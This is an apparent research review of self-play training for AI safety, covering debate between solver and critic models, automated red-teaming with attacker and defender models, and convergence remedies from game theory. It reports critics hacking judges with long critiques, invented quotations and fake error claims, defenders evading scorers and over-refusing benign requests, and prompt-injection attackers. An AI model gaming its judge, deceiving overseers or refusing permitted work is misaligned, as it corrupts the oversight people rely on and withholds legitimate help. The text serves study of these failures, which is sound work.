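In the first debate runs, which had no word limit, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards long answers by writing longer and longer critiques, and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play, since the critic can adapt to the solution while the solver has to write one that will survive any critique.

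The minimax guarantee can hold in such a game and still be useless. It ensures that the solver gets at least the value of the game, but that value may be close to zero. If the critic can win whatever the solver writes, every solver strategy is optimal, including giving wrong answers.

Word limits restored the balance, and accuracy followed a similar course under every limit the researchers used. At 150 words, the loosest limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable. Even 150 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

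The critic still behaved badly under the limits. It sometimes found real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict against the solver. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected the solution. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who should argue the case whatever the truth. They accept that the critic may lie as long as the solver becomes more accurate.

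In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the answer key against a frozen solver. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy, and either would make it hard for a critic to win even when it has the right answer.

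### Does the starting point matter?

In the stag hunt, the equilibrium that self-play reaches depends on where it starts. An experiment by Kenton and colleagues bears on whether this also happens in debate. They instructed the solver to give wrong final answers, which made its accuracy much lower at the start. Training raised accuracy to about the same peak as without the instruction. The solver ended up ignoring the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. Training without a critic had a similar effect, so the recovery can't be attributed to debate.

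With a weakened judge, a critic instructed to mislead kept reporting arithmetic errors that did not exist throughout training, and the judge kept accepting these reports. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

An instruction is a mild test, because a model can stop following it. A model with goals of its own might not try to win, and two copies of it could cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore recommend starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

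### Weaker judges and extra rounds

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning step by step and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This made it unlikely to solve the problems alone, so it relied more on the debate. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer with a critic than without one, and letting the solver answer the critique helped further. With this rebuttal, the solver nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a critic but no rebuttal. Rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge.

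The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. But the solver's first response improved, and the developer keeps only that response.

All these experiments used language models as judges, and Carro and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about that. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, without further training, debate scientific and technological claims. Human judges were right 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% afterwards, but language models weaker than the debaters gained little in most settings. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. If reading a debate doesn't help a judge find the truth, there is no obvious reason why training debaters to win that judge's verdict would make them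 truthful.

### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with an open Qwen model as solver and critic. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems partly explains the different result. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments).

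The two findings are compatible because the solver can learn from unfair verdicts as long as right answers get a higher reward than wrong ones. The following example, again with invented numbers, compares three critics for a solver whose answers are right 60% of the time.

| Critic | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reward gained by being right | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
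| Fair | 90% | 30% | 0.6 | 82% |
| Harsh about everything | 30% | 10% | 0.2 | 54% |
| Unbeatable | 0% | 0% | 0 | 40% |

The solver still has an incentive to find correct answers against the harsh critic, even though the judge is right barely more than half the time, but it has no such incentive against the unbeatable critic. A rise in accuracy during training therefore doesn't show that the critic is harmless. If the critic keeps getting more persuasive, the solver's incentive may shrink until accuracy levels off or falls, as it did in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

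### Judge hacking without an opponent

A model can learn to exploit a judge without playing a game. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trains a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems and rewards it according to its own verdicts as a judge. The paper calls this self-play, although the model has no opponent. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead, with the same training method and data, raised accuracy slightly and left the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth about the same.

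The effect was larger when the judge was more lenient. The Qwen judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training, which left many errors to exploit. A Llama model that accepted only 13% showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

Adding an opponent doesn't help if it can't tell the judge anything useful. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions by the same model and gave a reward of 1 to the solution the judge preferred and 0 to the other. This is a two-player constant-sum game between copies of one model, so it has the reward structure that the minimax theorem requires, but neither copy could point out the other's mistakes. The model hacked the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

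The judge's weaknesses may also be easier to learn than the task. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving problems. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge works on nearly every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

### Does the critic have to be trained?

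If a fixed critic worked as well as one that learns, developers could avoid self-play and its convergence problems. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested this in 2026 by simulating training. For each question, the researchers had a model write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair of solution and critique. They then simulated stronger players by selecting among these texts, without changing any model's weights.

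Their method, best-of-n, draws n texts at random from a pool of N and keeps the one with the highest score. If a text's score ranks r-th from the bottom, the probability of choosing it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With n = 1, each of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being chosen. With n = 10, the best one has an 18% chance and the top ten together have 89%. The critic first chooses among its critiques of each solution, then the solver chooses among the solutions based on how well each survives critique. Increasing n for one player makes only that player stronger.

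The experiments used 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. On the programming questions, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, even when the critic chose its critiques at random. A stronger critic produced no measurable further gain. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

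This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that training against a frozen critic did no better than training without one, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Choosing the best of ten solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which the solver can discover tricks that work on every question. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together form another fixed grader, which a solver can eventually learn to exploit.

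Arcadia Alignment raises the similar possibility that a stronger critic may help only once the solver has begun to exploit the weaker one. Its sample was also too small to detect modest benefits. Best-of-n can't cycle, because it computes each player's choice directly from a fixed pool. It can therefore indicate whether strong play would favour correct answers in a given debate format, but not whether training would lead to that play.

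Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, but this did no better than leaving out the critic. Like the experiments with frozen critics, these were preliminary, so a better-designed rule for draws might still work.

### Prover-estimator debate that never got started

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a version of prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in a complicated argument. They trained both roles on questions about long texts, starting from Llama 3.2 1B, which has only one billion parameters. Larger language models checked the final subclaims and supplied labels for the estimator's training.

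Training had little effect. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear upward trend. In a sample debate from a somewhat larger trained model, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the text. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou's measurements are too weak to support their conclusion that the debaters reached degenerate strategies, and that the failure is structural and not a result of the models' size. The statistical distance between the trained prover and its starting version stayed almost flat, so the prover had hardly changed and hadn't converged to a bad equilibrium or any other. The main run lasted 100 iterations and updated the prover only once every five, or about 20 times.

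They also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, with similar results. But the eight-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 iterations, which took four days. The experiment also wasn't a faithful test of the zero-sum theory, because the estimator learned to match the labels on subclaims, not to minimise the prover's reward. It does show that the protocol can be hard to get working with small models. The prover has to write coherent subclaims and the estimator has to make informative guesses before either can learn much from the rewards.

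### Which of these failures does game theory predict?

The experiments reveal three kinds of failure, and the kind that the theory of self-play is best known for is missing.

| Failure | Evidence in debate training | What game theory implies |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | None clear, but no test could rule out slow cycles | Expected for many learning rules if good play requires randomising |
| Imbalance between players | The critic won almost every debate without word limits | Possible, because the value of a game can favour one player |
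| Judge hacking | Critics in both solver-critic experiments, and solvers trained without one | Expected if exploiting the judge is part of a best response |
| Failure to learn | The prover and estimator barely improved | Outside equilibrium theory, which assumes that players find good replies |

Cycling may be absent because the mathematics game gives each player something close to a dominant strategy. A correct, clearly written solution does well against almost any critic, and the critic does well by attacking every solution, so neither player has much reason to keep changing strategy. The critic did attack everything late in training, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. The explanation also suggests that cycling might appear on questions without clear answers, where one style of argument might beat a second but lose to a third, so that the debaters keep switching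 styles.

Imbalance and judge hacking are flaws in the game the developer designed, so better convergence wouldn't fix them. A critic that wins by writing at great length is playing well by the rules. Equilibrium theory would predict such strategies if the developer knew all the judge's weaknesses in advance, but in practice developers discover those weaknesses by watching debaters exploit them.

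Failure to learn is easy to mistake for a bad equilibrium because rewards stop improving in both cases. How far the trained model has moved from its starting version helps to tell them apart. In the DeepMind runs, both players changed a great deal before levelling off. Guan and Hou's prover stayed close to where it began, so its flat rewards are weak evidence of where longer training would have led.

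## Does automated red-teaming inherit the same failures?

In automated red-teaming, a classifier usually scores the defender's replies. Recognising a harmful reply is easier than deciding who is right about a hard question, as a debate judge must. But the defender also has to stay useful to ordinary users, which isn't naturally part of the attacker's objective. Whether red-teaming inherits the same failures therefore depends largely on how the rewards account for usefulness.

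### A theorem about safe replies

Liu and colleagues prove their safety theorem for an idealised version of Self-RedTeam. A reward model scores an unsafe reply −1, a safe reply between 0 and 1, and a refusal always 0. The defender receives this score and the attacker receives its negative.

Suppose the attacker and defender are in equilibrium, but some prompt would still draw an unsafe reply. The attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would always score −1. In equilibrium the attacker can't improve its score by switching strategies, so the defender must already be scoring −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that they are in equilibrium. The proof requires only that the attacker could have sent the prompt, so it also covers prompts that never came up in training.

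The proof assumes that the defender has one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually choose their replies at random. Suppose a prompt has a safe and helpful reply worth 1 and an unsafe reply worth −1. A defender that gives each half the time averages 0. If the attacker already has other prompts that keep the defender's score at 0, it gains nothing by sending this one, so the pair can be in equilibrium even though the defender would answer this prompt unsafely half the time. The guarantee still holds for plainly harmful requests, where no safe reply earns more than 0, because any chance of an unsafe reply makes the average negative.

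The theorem applies only at an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training didn't reach one. By the end of training, the defender was harmless almost 100% of the time against its own attacker, but disguised harmful requests from a separate benchmark still succeeded 37% of the time against their largest model (14 billion parameters). That is down from 74% before training, and lower than the 51% for a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. At an equilibrium the rate would be zero, at least as scored by the reward model.

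### Is refusing everything an equilibrium?

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) object in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the theorem's equilibria include useless defenders. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts to which no reply can earn more than 0. A defender that refuses everything then has no reason to change, and the attacker can't push the defender's reward below 0, so the pair is in equilibrium. An ideal defender, which gives the best safe reply to every prompt, can also be in equilibrium with an attacker that sends only harmful requests.

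The defender gets a payoff of 0 in both equilibria, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value. La Malfa and colleagues nevertheless present them as giving the lowest and highest payoffs a defender can get in equilibrium. The defenders in the two equilibria behave differently only on prompts that the attacker never sends, but those include users' ordinary requests.

The objection is correct for the game in the theorem, but Liu and colleagues trained their models on different rewards. The defender gains h for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses f for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a benign one. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's total.

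| | Defender refuses | Defender answers harmlessly | Defender answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
| **Benign prompt** | h − f | h + f | f − h |

The best reply to any prompt earns h + f, so the value of this game is h + f. In equilibrium the defender must earn that much on every prompt the attacker could send, because otherwise the attacker would send one where it earns less. The defender must therefore refuse every prompt the classifier labels harmful and harmlessly answer every prompt it labels benign. Refusing everything is not an equilibrium here, since the attacker would switch to benign prompts, and neither is randomising between safe and unsafe replies. The rewards used in training therefore support a stronger theorem than the published one, provided the attacker can choose its prompts freely and the network can represent such a defender.

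These rewards still don't measure the quality of an answer. When Liu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on them alone, its win rate on a test of open-ended answers fell from 37% to 21%. Adding ordinary training examples raised it to 38%. The equilibrium also doesn't prevent excessive refusals during training. In one variant, the models could not reason privately before replying, and a Llama defender answered only 53% of benign requests that were phrased to look harmful. With private reasoning and the ordinary examples, it answered 94%.

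MAGIC, a system from Wen and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition of equilibrium. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that MAGIC treats the contest as a sequential game and aims for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best reply to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker has no reason to send. If a helpful answer to a benign prompt earns more than a refusal, refusing everything is not a subgame perfect equilibrium, even under the theorem's original rewards. But training gives the defender no feedback on prompts that never come up, so it is unclear why a learner would reach this kind of equilibrium rather than another.

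### Can one set of weights play both roles?

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that using one network for both roles, as Self-RedTeam does, weakens the contest because every update to one role changes the other. Their argument needs some revision before it can be tested.

Let J be the defender's expected reward, so that the attacker's is −J. Changing the shared weights affects J both through the prompts the model writes and through the replies it gives. The gradient of J therefore has two parts,

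a = E[r ∇log π(prompt)] and d = E[r ∇log π(reply | prompt)],

where r is the defender's reward and π is the probability that the network assigns to a text. The full gradient is a + d for the defender's objective and −(a + d) for the attacker's. Added together, they cancel exactly, and a network that followed both would never change.

La Malfa and colleagues instead give the combined update as d − a. This is correct only if each role's gradient covers only its own moves, so that the defender follows d and the attacker follows −a. Self-RedTeam trains this way, apart from some rescaling, because each role's reward adjusts only the probabilities of the words written in that role.

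Now take a small step of size η along d − a. To first order, the better replies raise the defender's reward by

η(‖d‖² − a·d),

and the harder prompts lower it by

η(‖a‖² − a·d).

If each role had its own weights, the a·d terms would be missing. Sharing weights slows both roles by the same amount when a·d is positive and speeds both up when it is negative. For example, if ‖a‖² and ‖d‖² are both 1 and a·d is 0.6, each role improves at only 40% of the speed it would have with separate weights. The defender's average reward stays flat with shared or separate weights because the two roles' improvements cancel, so a developer watching the reward would not notice the slowdown.

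The argument therefore shows how shared weights could weaken both players, but it doesn't show that a·d is positive in practice. La Malfa and colleagues also point out that the update makes the model avoid prompts that its defender already handles. Sharing weights doesn't cause this, since an attacker with its own weights would drop failed prompts too.

Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a separate adapter for each role. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, here about 1% to 3% of the model's size. They tested the two methods against each other on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each attack succeeded.

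| Attacker | Defender | Success, 3-billion-parameter models | Success, 7-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Original Qwen model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Original Qwen model | 18% | 9% |

The last two rows are more informative because only the attacker changes between them. They are consistent with the claim that shared weights produce weaker attackers, but the methods also train different numbers of weights and use different learning rates. Part of the gap between the smaller models arose because the Self-RedTeam attacker often failed to write a usable prompt. Training one shared adapter for both roles would give a cleaner comparison.

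Some runs with separate adapters broke down into meaningless text, and at 14 billion parameters Self-RedTeam resisted attacks slightly better on most of the benchmarks.

### When does a reward for helpfulness break the game?

Suppose a defender earns s for safety plus b for helpfulness, while the attacker earns −s. The payoffs add up to b, which varies with the reply, so the game is general-sum. On some borderline prompt, a refusal might give s = 0 and b = 0, while a detailed answer gives s = −0.3 and b = 0.5. The detailed answer earns the defender 0.2 and the attacker 0.3, so both do better than they would with a refusal. An equilibrium can therefore include slightly unsafe replies, and the safety proof fails because switching to refusal no longer helps the defender.

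Self-RedTeam avoids this by making the attacker lose exactly as much reward as the defender gains for helpfully answering a benign prompt.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps helpfulness out of the contest. Its system, AdvGRPO, rewards the defender for helpful answers to benign prompts from a fixed dataset, which the attacker can't influence. Like a debater's penalty that depends only on the debater's own strategy, this reward leaves the game with the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. The attacker's extra rewards for well-written prompts do too, as long as they depend only on the attacker's own text. The theory of low regret therefore still applies. This doesn't guarantee safety, because a network that can't reliably tell harmful prompts from benign ones may give up some safety to be more helpful.

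Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame is explicitly non-zero-sum. This gives its designers more freedom to reward usefulness, but convergence to an equilibrium needs separate evidence, as in any general-sum game. AdvGame trains two separate models by showing each one better and worse examples of its own outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGame's designers chose this method because GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that AdvGRPO uses, had been unstable in their setting.

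### Extra rewards that leave the equilibria alone

Developers also add rewards to keep outputs in the right format or to speed up learning, which is known as reward shaping. Some kinds of shaping provably leave the equilibria unchanged. The simplest is a reward that depends only on what the other player did, since it can't affect which of a player's own moves is best.

Another kind is useful in longer conversations. The developer assigns a number Φ to every stage of the conversation, such as an estimate of how close the attacker is to success, and pays the attacker

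Φ(after the turn) − Φ(before the turn)

at each turn. These payments add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is 0 at the end of every conversation, the total is fixed before anyone has moved, so every strategy keeps its place relative to the others. The attacker gets earlier feedback, but the equilibria are the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a different scheme, which scores each turn separately by how harmful the reply is. This also gives early feedback, but an attacker then gets almost nothing for a turn that draws a refusal, even if that turn helps it succeed later.

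Self-RedTeam's extra rewards don't meet either condition. Both roles earn them for following a format, and the attacker also earns them for preserving the harmful or benign intent of the request it started from. Liu and colleagues propose treating these rewards as constraints on which strategies are allowed. The game then remains zero-sum and the theorem holds, but only against attackers that obey the constraints. Real attackers don't have to, so a prompt that breaks the constraints may still draw an unsafe reply in equilibrium, because the simulated attacker would have lost too much reward by writing it.

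Yu and colleagues' system, DACE, gives the attacker a bonus for rarely used kinds of attack, and they acknowledge that this makes the game general-sum. The bonus doubles when the attack succeeds, so it also depends on the defender's reply. On any one prompt, however, the attacker and defender still have opposing incentives. The bonus changes which prompts are best for the attacker, but not which reply is best for the defender. The bonus also changes as the record of past attacks grows, which undermines the convergence proof in the same way as a debate judge that keeps learning.

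### Attackers that settle on one trick

A defender can only learn from the attacks it faces, so it matters whether the attacker keeps finding new kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues found that self-play made the attacks more varied. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported similar problems on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent products. It specialises in prompt injection, hiding instructions in material such as web pages so that an AI system follows them instead of its user. The attacker's reward depends on whether the hidden instruction works, while the defender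 has to resist it and finish its original task. The game isn't generally zero-sum, because neither player succeeds if the attack fails and the defender doesn't finish the task.

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a few kinds of attack (mode collapse). Adding many defenders with different strengths made the attacks diverse again, because the attacker had to find each defender's weaknesses. In one demonstration with nine defenders, attacks found against one didn't always work against the other eight. Those nine were frozen, though, so the demonstration shows the value of varied opponents more than that of opponents that learn.

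Microsoft researchers have measured the narrowing more closely. In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that attackers lost diversity during joint training with GRPO, and that two recent methods for preventing such losses didn't solve the problem. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this in three runs. An embedding turns each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Diversity retention is

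average distance between the trained attacker's attacks on the same request ÷ the same average before training.

After 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender, the three runs had retained 63%, 61% and 63%. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from almost nothing to between 58% and 85%. Attacks also became longer, and the embeddings of longer texts tend to be closer together. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the retained share to about 70%, so length explains some of the loss, but not most.

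A follow-up by the same researcher, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested whether the defender's learning caused the drop in attacker diversity. It compared joint training with two alternatives, one with a frozen defender and one in which the attacker learned at half speed.

| | Defender learns | Defender frozen | Defender learns, attacker at half speed |
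|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 12 updates | 89% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Diversity retained after 24 updates | 55% | 52% | 71% |
| Attacks that succeed against the untrained defender after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker's attacks became just as repetitive against a defender that never changed, so self-play isn't necessary for mode collapse. A learning defender seems to have delayed the collapse, but there was only one run of each kind. The first two runs had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their diversity already differed by then, so the gap in diversity after 12 updates may be partly luck.

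A more likely cause is the reward, which depended only on success. Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general from the first update, and attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others. This advantage compounds with each update. Suppose two styles of attack start out equally common and succeed 50% and 40% of the time, and each update multiplies a style's weight by e raised to its success rate. After 24 updates, the better style is e^2.4, or about 11, times as common as the other and makes up 92% of attacks. The defender then rarely faces the other style, even though it still works 40% of the time.

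This shouldn't last in a zero-sum game with a well-trained defender, because the defender would learn to block the common style and force the attacker to switch or mix styles. The defender in Tava's joint run learned too slowly to do this. Each of its updates took only about 12 small steps, and more than half of the attacks in training still succeeded towards the end. The relative speed of the two players may therefore explain why Liu and colleagues saw lasting diversity and the Microsoft researchers didn't, though their experiments also differed in training method, models and length.

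### Do defenders forget old attacks?

If a defender forgets how to resist old attacks while it learns to resist new ones, the attacker can go back to them and the players can cycle. Yu and colleagues call this adversarial forgetting. They take the attacks that worked at some earlier time t₀ and calculate

F = average of (success rate now − success rate at t₀).

If F, the attack's current success rate minus its rate at t₀, is clearly above zero, that counts as forgetting. This test can miss cases where the defender has forgotten. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time at t₀, falls to 10% after the defender learns to resist it, and later climbs back to 80%. The defender has forgotten most of what it learned, yet F is −0.1. Comparing the current success rate with the lowest rate since t₀ would detect this.

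Their clearest evidence of trouble is that MAGIC's attacker got worse with further training. On four models it had not trained against, its average success rate was 44% after 150 steps but only 14% after 300, well below the untrained model's 33%. The success rate of DACE's attacker rose from 63% to 68% over the same period.

Yu and colleagues attribute MAGIC's decline to a collapse in the variety of its attacks, but their figures only partially support this. They sort attacks into 120 categories. Late in training, MAGIC's attacker used 55 of them and DACE's used 106. However, their formal definition of collapse uses entropy, which measures how evenly attacks are spread over the categories. MAGIC's entropy was 71% of the maximum and DACE's was 72%, so by that measure the two attackers were almost equally varied. MAGIC's attacker may therefore have declined for another reason, such as specialising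 in its own partner.

DACE's defender also practises on old attacks, favouring those that still seem dangerous or haven't been tested much. To look for cycling, Yu and colleagues paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Both sides' later versions did better against every opponent. Attackers succeeded at most 1.9% of the time against defenders from later stages.

Wallace and colleagues found much the same on the attacking side. In a smaller experiment using the GPT-Red method, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to block its current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found a new one. Since later attackers could still beat old defenders, they seem to have been adding to their skills rather than rotating through them. Without the cross-play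 results, a developer could easily mistake the falls and recoveries for a cycle.

### Which failures carry over?

These cross-play results are better evidence against cycling than anything from debate training, though neither run rules out cycling in other systems. MAGIC's attacker got worse against unfamiliar defenders, but that isn't cycling unless old strategies return.

DACE's defenders have almost the same weakness as the Go program KataGo had after its nine-round arms race. They do well against attacks they met in training and much worse against new ones. In the cross-play tests, DACE's attackers beat defenders from the same stage of training at most 3.4% of the time. On the same set of harmful requests, an outside automated attack program succeeded 23% to 43% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded on 79% of requests against one DACE defender,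 which had trained only on single prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks written by GPT-Red, also improved a great deal but did not become immune. In tests on types of attack and task excluded from its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

Automated red-teaming can also stall when one player is much stronger than the other. GRPO compares each attack with others on the same request, so if every attack fails, they all get the same reward and the attacker learns nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone first, so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start. In debate, the critic had to be held back with word limits for a similar reason.

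Both players can also exploit the judge. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers often won by steering the defender into ambiguous cases, where the automatic grader counted a reasonable reply as a violation. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to penalise defenders for switching languages, which would have let them evade the scorer. But Liu and colleagues' defenders also improved when judged by models that had played no part in their training, so exploiting the judge can't explain all of their progress. An independent judge can check for a false refusal or a harmful reply more easily than for a subtle error in a proof, so exploitation of the judge is easier to detect in red-teaming than in debate.

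Mode collapse has a different cause. It can occur when the defender is frozen, so explaining it doesn't require a lack of convergence or a bad equilibrium. A method that guaranteed convergence could still fail if its attacker stopped exploring. Excessive refusal comes from how developers reward usefulness. Penalizing the attacker when the defender answers benign prompts well ensures that refusing everything is not an equilibrium, but the Llama defender trained under that rule still answered barely half of its benign requests.

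## Which remedies are known, and what does each guarantee?

Most known remedies address cycling, but so far judge hacking has been a bigger problem in debate training, and attackers that stop exploring have been a bigger problem in red-teaming. Several remedies have strong proven guarantees, but usually for games much simpler than a debate.

### Forecasting the opponent's next move

In matching pennies, simultaneous gradient play spirals outwards because each player reacts to the opponent's current strategy, which has already changed by the time the reaction takes effect. An optimistic update makes each player forecast that change. If Even wants to raise xy, Odd wants to lower it and h is the step size, the update is

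new x = x + 2hy − h(previous y), and new y = y − 2hx + h(previous x).

The first rule can be rewritten as new x = x + h[y + (y − previous y)], so Even responds to where Odd will be if Odd repeats its last movement.

An extragradient update makes its forecast with a trial step. The players work out where an ordinary step would take them both, return to where they were, and take the real step using the gradients from the trial point:

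trial x = x + hy, and trial y = y − hx;

new x = x + h(trial y), and new y = y − h(trial x).

Each real step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − h² + h⁴. This factor is below 1 when h is below 1, so the spiral turns inwards. The table gives the distance as a multiple of the starting distance for h = 0.1, ignoring the limits on x and y.

| Steps | Plain gradient play | Optimistic | Extragradient |
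|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 12 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 0.0063 | 0.0069 |

The optimistic update is cheaper because it reuses the previous gradient, while extragradient has to compute two gradients per step.

De Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, prove that the last iterate of optimistic play converges exponentially fast in every zero-sum game with payoff xᵀAy, where x and y are lists of numbers and A is a matrix. The step size must be below 1/√(3μ), where μ is the largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ. For the payoff xy, this limit is about 0.58. With larger steps, play from some starting points doesn't converge.

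*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) had already applied the optimistic update to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates data and another is trained to tell it from real data. In a toy problem where the generator only had to learn the mean of a distribution, ordinary gradient play circled the right answer at every step size, while optimistic play reached it. GANs trained with an optimistic version of Adam, a standard optimiser, also scored better at generating images than those trained with ordinary Adam.

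The theorem requires payoffs that are linear in each player's choice, and a network's payoff isn't linear in its weights. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) extends convergence to a wider class of "coherent" problems, which have exactly the same solutions as a related set of inequalities on the gradients. There is no practical way to check this condition for a language model. Letcher's zero-sum counterexample shows that optimistic updates still cycle in some games.

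If the players share interests, convergence to an equilibrium may be undesirable. Suppose one player chooses any number x, the other chooses any number y, and each receives a payoff of xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both earn nothing. De Montbrun and Renault's results imply that, from almost every starting point, optimistic play moves away from this equilibrium and both payoffs grow without limit. De Montbrun and Renault also give a variant that always converges to an equilibrium in games of this form, which here would lead both players to x = y = 0.

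Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) prove in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria* that optimistic mirror descent with a small enough fixed step size has one of two outcomes in two-player general-sum games. Either the players come within ε of a Nash equilibrium at some point during training, though not necessarily at the end, or their average joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which anyone who committed to a fixed action would do strictly worse. In the second case the players' strategies keep changing, and the players may earn more than they would at a Nash equilibrium. In Shapley's game, for example, each player earns 1/2 on the cycle but 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium. The proof doesn't carry over to three or more players.

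### Staying close to a reference strategy

Developers can also stop a spiral by pulling each player towards a fixed reference strategy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study a method of this kind called magnetic mirror descent. If π(a) is the current probability of action a, ρ(a) its probability under the reference strategy (the "magnet"), and q(a) its expected payoff against the current opponent, then

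new π(a) is proportional to [π(a) × ρ(a)^(τh) × e^(h q(a))]^(1/(1 + τh)),

where τ is the strength of the pull. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' last strategies converge exponentially fast if h is at most τ/L², where L measures how sharply one player's payoffs respond to the other's strategy. Unlike the optimistic theorem, this one covers the probabilities that players actually use in a finite game.

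However, the players converge to an equilibrium of a changed game, in which they also pay for moving away from the reference. A simpler version of the method for matching pennies shows the resulting bias. Its update is

new x = (x + hy + τhx₀) / (1 + τh), and new y = (y − hx + τhy₀) / (1 + τh),

where x₀ and y₀ are the reference strategies. Suppose Even's reference always shows heads (x₀ = 1), Odd's is a fair coin (y₀ = 0), and τ and h are both 0.1. Play settles at about x = 0.01 and y = −0.10. Even's strategy is almost a fair coin, but Odd shows heads only 45% of the time, so an opponent who always shows tails would win about 0.1 per round from Odd.

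A weaker pull reduces the bias but slows learning. With τ = 0.01 the bias is about a tenth as large, but h must also be ten times smaller, and convergence takes about a hundred times as many steps.

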